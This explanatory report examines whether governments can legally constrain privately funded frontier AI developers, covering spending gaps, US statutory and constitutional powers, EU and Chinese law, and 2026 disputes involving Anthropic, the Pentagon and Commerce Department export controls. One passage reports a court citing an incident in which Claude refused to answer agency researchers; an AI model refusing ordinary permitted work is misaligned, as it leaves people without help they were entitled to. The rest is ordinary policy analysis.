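# Can governments constrain privately funded frontier AI, and would doing so hand rivals an advantage?

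## Who pays for frontier AI, and why does that raise a question about government control?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which can write software, answer questions in most subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer. A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the best existing models, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are private companies funded almost entirely by private money, unlike much of modern science. Governments have usually guided research by paying for it, so they need another way to influence research they don't fund. People disagree about whether governments have one, and about whether using it would mainly benefit foreign competitors.

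### How developers make a frontier model

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces an AI system from the chip factory to the end user. The first stage, making specialised chips, depends on a few companies. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies every machine that prints the finest circuits. Chip buyers, most of which build data centres, pay for this stage.

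A data centre houses thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips, with the power and cooling to run them together. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the largest cloud businesses, which rent computing time to others. Meta builds mainly for itself, and Oracle builds for customers such as OpenAI. So some developers own their machines and others rent them. Google also designs chips, trains models and sells products that use them.

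The developer next trains the model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called *weights*. The training software feeds text, code and images through the model, compares its predictions with the real material and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next predictions more accurate. It repeats this across thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in all this training. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The developer pays for training with sales revenue and investors' money, and much of what it spends goes to the owner of the data centre.

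The developer then tests the model for skill and for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and pays most of the cost of that too. Governments take some part in this testing. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that lets developers volunteer their models to federal evaluators.

Before release, and sometimes for long afterwards, the company's own staff use the model to write code and do research. This *internal deployment* is invisible to customers. To release a model, a developer can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which makes the model closed and helps to recover the cost. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an *open-weight model*. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US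 House of Representatives, says that most leading American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open. The choice matters for control because people can copy a weight file in seconds and the developer cannot recall it.

### The private money and the public money

Capital expenditure, the money companies put into long-lived assets, is the most convenient measure of private spending because listed companies tell shareholders how much they plan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans of the four largest spenders. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the US computing research programme's annual report to Congress, gives the official figure for federal AI research spending. The Congressional Research Service provides the total for all federal research.

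| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, planned for calendar 2026 | $720–740 billion | Data centres, chips and other capital projects, most of them for AI |
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2024, actual | $3.9 billion | Projects mainly about AI ($2.24 billion) and the AI share of other computing research ($1.67 billion) |
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2025, estimated | $4.2 billion | The same two parts ($2.36 billion and $1.83 billion) |
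| Federal AI research, fiscal 2026, requested | $2.8 billion | The same two parts ($1.83 billion and $0.99 billion) |
| All federal research and development, fiscal 2026, requested | $181.4 billion | Every agency and every field |

On these figures, the four companies plan to spend roughly 260 times what the president requested for federal AI research, or about 175 times the higher estimate for the year before. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, they spent over $210 billion, more than the $192.2 billion the federal government was expected to spend on research and development in all fields in fiscal 2025.

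The ratio does not measure who does more research, because the two figures cover different things. Capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries, which federal grants often pay. It includes cloud capacity that ordinary businesses rent and machines that will only run finished models. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), citing the New York Times, puts the four-company total at more than $720 billion and says only that most of it goes to AI.

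More than half of the $0.99 billion in the second part of the federal figure goes to the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, and the largest share of that supports the handling of large datasets. The federal total is also a request, which Congress may ignore. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university computer science, and Congress approved $8.75 billion. Actual AI research spending in fiscal 2026 is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

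Neither these corrections nor the newer promises come close to closing a roughly hundredfold gap. GovExec (2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy. Scientific American (2026) reported a White House pledge of $5 billion for AI in science, which agencies would have to find within their budgets. Even $5 billion is less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend in a year.

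Public funding used to matter more. NSF's budget document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* credits the agency's long support of AI research with laying the groundwork for today's systems, which seems fair. But the ideas are now openly published, and the expensive part is computing. Chan notes that university researchers cannot get computing resources comparable to those of the companies. NITRD describes the federal programme as deliberately complementing industry's investment, which in effect concedes that industry leads.

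The companies cannot cover the whole bill from their own earnings either. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters analysis of the four companies and Oracle, which found that they generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations between January and September 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. They made up the difference with reserves, borrowing and share sales. Investors have started to worry, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects a fall in technology shares with plans by five companies to spend as much as $828 billion this year. Shareholders and lenders therefore have the power to cut off the money for frontier AI, and they base their decisions on returns.

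China's AI funding is more of a mix of private and state money. Alibaba, a private company, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the state has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund whose main targets include robotics and other physical uses of AI.

### Steering research by paying for it

A government that funds research can direct it without passing a law about the research itself, starting with the choice of subjects. In September 2025, the White House told agency heads to concentrate federally funded research on AI, quantum science, nuclear energy and a few other fields, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

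A university that accepts a grant agrees to rules on how it spends the funds, keeps records and handles hazards. Often it must also run a review board that must approve certain experiments, such as those on human subjects, before they begin. American biosafety rules for genetic engineering also apply to laboratories through their grants. Funders commonly set terms for publication too, such as requiring the university to publish its results openly or, in sensitive fields, to show them to officials first.

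The government's power to stop funding research underlies all of this. According to George Mason University's summary, the fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the NSF by more than half and close its directorate for the social and behavioural sciences. Congress can refuse, as it did the year before, but a research field that depends on grants has to take such a proposal seriously.

Grant conditions are binding because the recipient agreed to them in exchange for money, and anyone who dislikes them can decline the grant. The usual penalty for breaking them is losing the funds. Regulation applies to everyone within its scope, whether they agreed or not, and the state can enforce it with fines or court orders. Regulation is stronger but much harder to put in place, because the government needs legal authority over the activity and the rules have to survive court challenges.

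Frontier developers do not depend on research grants to train their models, so governments have little funding to withdraw or attach conditions to. The NSF's entire AI request for fiscal 2026 is about $517 million, which the four companies spend in under six hours at their third-quarter pace. Developers now also control the other elements of the grant system. Each decides for itself whether an internal committee reviews a risky project and what to publish. Chan observes that American AI companies have pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings, and he describes policy on AI risks as underdeveloped and largely left to the private sector.

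### What governments still hold

Legislation is the most direct replacement for control through funding. A statute can apply to any company within the country's jurisdiction, regardless of who funds it, and California and New York have already passed laws on frontier developers.

Government purchasing most resembles the old grant conditions. An agency can refuse to buy a model that fails certain tests, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that companies will compete on whatever measures federal buyers use. But purchasing only influences developers that want the contract, and a developer with plenty of other customers can turn it down.

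Governments can influence data centre construction through permits, since a data centre needs land, a grid connection and a great deal of electricity, all of which involve officials. Chan wants faster permits because he regards energy as a bottleneck for American AI, but governments could also delay permits to slow construction. Permits would give them little control over which models are trained in a data centre once it is built.

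Governments can also use *export control*, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. They apply it to *dual-use technology*, meaning technology with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Frontier models are dual-use because a model that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Advanced chips are also dual-use, since the same processors can serve medical research and weapons design. Export controls on these chips, which the United States first announced in 2022, have been its main tool for shaping AI development abroad.

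### Four kinds of limit

"Constraining AI development" can mean several different things, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others.

A limit on *training* prevents or delays the creation of a model. Some researchers have proposed requiring licences for training runs above a compute threshold. Cloud providers would have to check for a licence before supplying the machines.

A limit on *internal use* lets a company train a model but restricts how the company uses it in-house, for example by requiring safeguards before the model helps build its successor. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the public don't cover this stage.

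A limit on *release* makes publication or sale depend on tests or official approval. The developer may keep using and improving the model in the meantime. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out reading its voluntary scheme as a mandatory licence of this kind.

A limit on *foreign access* keeps people abroad from obtaining chips or model weights, or from using a model. It need not slow development at home, and governments often adopt it to stay ahead of a rival, though it may cost domestic companies foreign sales.

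Rules on how a hospital, a bank or an employer uses AI fall outside all four. Koonin thinks these rules are workable and already under way. His doubts are about attempts to control frontier development.

### The two doubts

If a government does not fund frontier AI, its remaining legal powers may not be enough to change what private developers train, use internally or release.

The *rival argument* is that a country that restrains its own AI developers will lose its lead to another state, usually China, that does not restrain its own. *The lead* is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months.

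Koonin makes a version of both claims. He writes that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist", and that nations which accept binding limits while their adversaries carry on put themselves at a strategic disadvantage. But his first claim is about what the whole world can build, and a law that fails to limit that might still change how a particular company behaves. He also allows that domestic oversight can bring transparency and accountability.

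The spending figures also weaken part of his case. He describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, and argues that an outsider could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines from weather forecasting. But a model of that size is almost certainly well short of today's frontier. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the largest training runs need thousands of chips at sites that use a lot of power, some of them visible in satellite images, and that the small number of suppliers makes enforcement easier. They also warn that better algorithms may reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, which would make this enforcement advantage smaller.

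The doubt that governments can constrain AI developers is somewhat at odds with the worry that doing so would help rivals. A law that doesn't change what developers do can hardly make a country lose its lead, so the worry about rivals applies only if the law works. The exception would be a law that drove developers abroad, which would weaken the country without constraining them.

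## What legal powers does a government have over research it does not fund?

Under American law, the government can regulate privately funded research, but it cannot do so through grant conditions. A drug company that pays for its own clinical trials, for example, still needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it gives a new compound to people. To regulate research it does not fund, the government has to pass a statute or apply an existing one, and companies can challenge either in court.

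### Powers that need a new statute

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, and the Supreme Court reads this power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could ban growing cannabis at home for personal use because, in aggregate, it affects a national market. A frontier training run uses chips, electricity and staff from many places, usually in the hope of selling the result nationwide. A challenge to Congress's basic authority over training would almost certainly fail. The same authority covers internal use of the model, its release, and foreign access to it.

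States have the *police power*, a general authority to legislate for health and safety that needs no specific grant in the Constitution. Federal law displaces state law where the two conflict, and a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere. Within those limits, the power is broad. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were in other states. California could probably set terms in the same way for AI models sold to Californians. It would have more trouble requiring a license for a training run in Texas if nobody in California could yet use the model.

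Licensing is the strongest form such a statute can take, because it forbids an act until an official approves it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest legal analysis of licensing for AI. Mark and Scher work at organisations concerned with AI risk and favour strict limits. They would require approval before training a model, before publishing its weights and before selling access to it over the internet. They draw on aircraft certification, the staged approval of drugs, and the licensing of nuclear reactors, which need one permit to build and another to operate. None of their three approvals covers internal deployment, though an operating licence like the one for reactors could.

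A disclosure duty requires a company to report its plans, test results or accidents. It can apply at any stage, including internal use, but does not by itself stop any activity. Courts usually accept duties to state plain facts about a product but are more suspicious of duties to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Reporting training compute is closer to stating plain facts than explaining one's views on social harm is.

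Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Judges can apply ordinary negligence law without a new statute, and the duty to take reasonable care can extend to training, testing and release. But the company still decides how much to spend on care, and liability does little to prevent harms larger than it could pay for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using liability to encourage developers to seek voluntary certification from private bodies authorised by the government. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, an incentive that works only if developers expect to lose some of those lawsuits.

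### Powers already on the books

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that the US government would need new law to fully track chips and license the training and release of frontier models, but that several existing statutes give it part of that power. They judged the Defense Production Act and the export control rules among the most promising.

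The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and give them priority. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, of which the important one here is collecting information.

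President Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act in 2023 when he ordered developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests. Until then, the Commerce Department had mostly used the power to survey defence industries, and its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. Opponents said the act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues, who defend the reporting requirement, call that argument legally dubious. Mark and Scher make a version of it, but about a different use of the act. They doubt that it could support a ban on releasing model weights. Reporting seems to be the safer use, and nobody sued over it before President Trump revoked the order.

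Title I became important in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the demands the government might make:

- Priority access to the product that other customers get is well established.
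- An order to supply Claude without the contractual limits on its use is a closer question. The government would call it the same product on new terms, and Anthropic would call it a product it doesn't sell. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocating services arguably favours the government.
- An order to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product, and the regulations let companies refuse, by default, to supply items they don't offer.

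The US government has rarely used its allocation power since the Korean War, so there is little precedent for anything beyond priority orders. Because disobeying an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately challenge the order in court. He also notes that the threat of an order can be enough to change a company's behaviour.

These Defense Production Act powers compel supply, so they are awkward tools for slowing development. Mark and Scher allow that a generous reading might let the president make cloud companies turn away customers the government hasn't vetted. The government can no longer use the act to seize weights or a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the act needs regular renewal. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress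 then extended it only to 30 September 2026. It was evidently still in use after that date, since The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that the president used it on 22 October to support the oil industry.

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its controls also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so they can affect who works on a model as well as who buys it. In January 2025, the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, then abandoned it in May before companies had to comply. Its rules generally exclude software that is already public, so open-weight models can fall outside them.

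Export control is the fastest of the old powers. Congress exempted it from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, as it did with an AI company in June 2026. Export controls do not forbid a company to train or sell a model in the United States, but a company that can't tell foreign users from American ones may have to withdraw the model from everyone to comply.

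The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, block or forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest, such as a foreign investment in a developer or the rental of American computers to a Chinese firm. The act does not cover a training run with no foreign element. It also exempts "informational materials", and a federal judge relied partly on that exemption when he blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Developers would probably argue that model weights qualify too.

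Two other possible powers are weaker. Bullock and colleagues mention a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that may let the president shut down computers in a national emergency, but they think it is unlikely to be used. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. This power might apply to a developer that breaks its public safety promises, but it wouldn't let the commission require developers to hold a licence.

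Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a private laboratory's discovery. But the Atomic Energy Act makes certain nuclear data secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep a private patent application secret, though a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research in general would require a new statute.

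### How far an agency can stretch an old law

For forty years, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

The *major-questions doctrine* adds a second hurdle. An agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a major question, and they cite private investment of over $100 billion in 2024. The four largest spenders now plan to spend several times that in a year, which strengthens the argument.

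In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could not use its authority to "regulate" importation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts denied that emergency or foreign-affairs statutes are exempt from the major-questions doctrine. But *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that only three justices found a violation of the doctrine. The other three in the majority relied on the wording of the statute.

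No majority supported applying the doctrine to emergency powers, but six justices voted to read an emergency statute narrowly. Mark and Scher had suggested five months before the decision that emergency powers might permit restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. That suggestion now looks less secure, at least for domestic restrictions. Blocking a particular deal with a foreign buyer is much closer to IEEPA's wording than a tariff is.

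All of this concerns old laws. If Congress passes a new law that explicitly bans releasing a certain kind of model without a licence, the agency doesn't have to stretch an old one. Congress must still give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but that requirement is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court declined to make it stricter in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Getting Congress to pass the law is harder than meeting this requirement.

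### Whether a model is speech

Developers would rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech more than on any other part of the Constitution. The argument that code is speech began with encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed an arms export licence. In 1996, a district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional.

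Mark and Scher compare model weights to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, and say that the *Bernstein* panel refused to protect it. That overstates the ruling, which left the status of object code undecided. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

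*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that a court must also consider what the code does when someone runs it. Later courts have mostly followed this approach, and the government has usually won. Mark and Scher cite decisions upholding restrictions on DVD-copying software and the prosecution of an engineer for exporting a nuclear reactor simulator.

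On this basis, they expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody reads. They seem right about algorithms, but there is a serious objection to their view of weights. Nobody reads a video game's file either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that games are protected speech. That protection rested on what the player sees and hears, and a developer could make the same argument about a model that produces essays.

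Whether a model's output is protected speech is also unsettled. Mark and Scher think that text a person makes with a model is that person's speech and that readers have a right to receive it, but that the model has no speech rights of its own. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Yet Curl and Rozenshtein point to federal rulings that blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws might suppress parody and satire. Rozenshtein adds that if training a model involves editorial choices, an order to retrain it could force a company to express values it rejects.

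Even if models are speech, the government can regulate them. A *content-neutral* rule, which doesn't depend on what anyone says, has to be substantially related to an important public interest. A *content-based* rule has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass. A limit on computing power is probably content-neutral. A rule against models explaining how to make a pathogen is content-based, though the public interest behind it is very strong.

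Mark and Scher think such a rule could pass the harder test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. The comparison is strongest for someone who helps a known group use a model. It is weaker for releasing a model's weights publicly, because the Court stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech.

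### Secret research and prior restraint

A *prior restraint* stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume it unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts applying the case consider whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is a rare case in which the government won. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and no higher court ruled on it.

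Mark and Scher examine a similar system for AI, in which an agency could declare sensitive research secret even if it is privately held. They admit that enforcing it would be a classic prior restraint. They therefore propose restricting only findings whose publication would meet the Pentagon Papers test, rather than imposing blanket bans.

That is good advice, but it leaves very little research to classify. The judge in *Progressive* knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher accept that AI had shown no comparable destruction when they wrote. A cheaper training method has many harmless uses, and somebody would have to spend a lot of money and take many more steps before it hurt anyone, so the damage is hard to call direct or immediate. *Progressive* is weak support in any case, because it is one trial judge's ruling and the secret got out anyway. That outcome also suggests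 that a court order is a poor way to contain an idea that several people already have.

A duty to guard secrets would be easier to defend than a restriction on publishing. Frontier developers already keep their best methods secret, so a law requiring them to protect those methods from theft would not silence anyone who wanted to publish. The government can also require secrecy from its own employees and contractors as a condition of the job.

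Licensing raises a milder form of the problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film approval board, the Supreme Court allowed licensing of speech only with safeguards. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from this and later cases: clear standards, quick decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. They think AI licensing could meet them, because safety tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, not to censor opinions. The main difficulty, which they concede, is that most of these tests evaluate a model by the text it produces. A court could easily decide that the tests are about content.

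### Fair procedure and compensation

Neither the federal government nor a state may take away property without *due process*, meaning fair procedure. A company has no property right in a licence it only hopes to get, but once it holds one, officials usually have to give it notice and a hearing before revoking it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a crash without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault.

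Courts have made an exception for emergencies, letting officials seize diseased food before hearing from the owner, and Mark and Scher expect similar treatment for a model that threatens the public. They recommend licences that expire, so that nobody gains a permanent entitlement. They don't think anyone could claim a constitutional right to innovate, and they expect complaints of unequal treatment to fail unless a regulator singles out one developer for no good reason.

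The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, which courts judge by weighing its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A ban on releasing a model leaves the developer in possession of the weights. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when a law stopped dealers from selling eagle-feather artefacts they already owned, which helps the government's case here.

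An order to hand over weights or secret methods would be riskier, because the U.S. Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it gave to regulators knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Governments therefore do better to announce such rules before companies invest. The usual remedy for a taking is payment, so a successful claim would make a constraint expensive but might not end it.

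### An example: a licence to train

Suppose Congress required a federal licence to start any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold President Biden's 2023 order used for its reporting duty. Developers could challenge the law in several ways.

| Challenge | Strength | Drafting that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has no power over training | Very weak | Findings about the national market in chips, computing and AI services |
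| The agency has exceeded its authority | Weak if the text is explicit | Name the licence, the threshold and the agency's power to change it |
| The licence is a prior restraint on speech | The most serious | A trigger based on computing, refusal only on stated safety and security grounds, a short deadline and quick court review |
| The agency's tests are arbitrary | Moderate | Published tests, written reasons and regular revision |
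| The agency revoked a licence unfairly | Moderate | A hearing first, except in an emergency, and licences for a fixed term |
| The law takes property | Weak for future runs | A transition period for runs already under way |

Against a free speech challenge, the government would argue that a threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what the model writes. Developers could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. An exemption left only a few large papers paying, and the Court ruled against the tax because it singled out the press, and a few members of the press in particular. A compute threshold also singles out a few large companies by the materials they use. The government's best reply is that large training runs create hazards that small ones don't, and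 Congress would need to collect evidence of this before it voted.

The grounds on which an agency can refuse a model probably matter more than what triggers its review. If it could refuse a model for being "harmful to society," it would have the open discretion that courts dislike. Its power would be much easier to defend in court if it could refuse only for poor security or because tests showed the model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

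A fixed threshold is easy to defend in court but becomes outdated. Ball observes that thresholds designed before reasoning models, which gain much of their skill in later rounds of training, would have missed models plainly at the frontier. He prefers to regulate the company as a whole, including the models it uses internally. That would also stop a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting one training run into several smaller ones, but it looks even more like singling out particular speakers. A reasonable compromise seems to be to count all rounds of training together and let the agency adjust the threshold using criteria in the statute.

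Delays in federal rulemaking could still make the licence obsolete before it takes effect. Mark and Scher write that a new rule faces up to 90 days of White House review, at least 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 more days of review. Approval to collect information from the companies takes longer still. The steps they list add up to 268 days, but their stated total of 208 omits the last 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these requirements.

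The exemption makes it harder for an agency to show a court that it considered the industry's objections, because it won't have heard them. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect immediately and have the agency take comments afterwards. The White House review rests on an executive order, so the president could waive it without Congress. With these choices, the law would probably survive a court challenge, but this is uncertain because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a model is speech.

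### Legal powers in the European Union and China

The EU regulates AI mainly through its power over the single market, regardless of who paid for the research. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on that market, wherever they were trained. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. EU law protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business, but judges ask whether limits on these freedoms are proportionate, without the strong American presumption against prior restraint. Because the act is tied to the market, it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

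China's constitution mentions free speech too, but its courts can't strike down a law for violating it. Regulators require security assessments for many AI services before the public can use them. The 2023 rules on generative AI also require a company that serves the public to use lawful sources of training data and to respect intellectual property and personal information in training. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. But officials have other ways to direct a private company, including licences, state investors and Communist Party committees inside the firm, and the company has little chance of resisting them in court.

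## What happened when the US government moved against private AI developers in 2026?

In 2026, the US government excluded one AI developer from military work, forced it to withdraw two models worldwide and asked another to delay a release. Congress passed no new law. Officials used existing purchasing rules and export controls, and companies took the threat of further controls seriously.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

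American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the department's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

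On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

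Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. That case involved section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model and that Anthropic could not access it once the military had installed it. The judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers.

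The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and found it sufficient that Claude's training might constrain military operations. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this act too.

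The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This seems to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court also examined. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The incident is weak evidence that a military version would fail in combat, though the court only asked whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable.

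The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, while the California court's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

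### A voluntary scheme for testing models

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order on such models but withdrew the first version at the last minute. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology executives had already gathered for the signing. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

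The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme with three main parts:

- Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get to use it early.
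- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services can repair their systems first.

The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore cannot cite the testing scheme as authority to require a licence, but another clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. One of those laws is the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

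### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the summer, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

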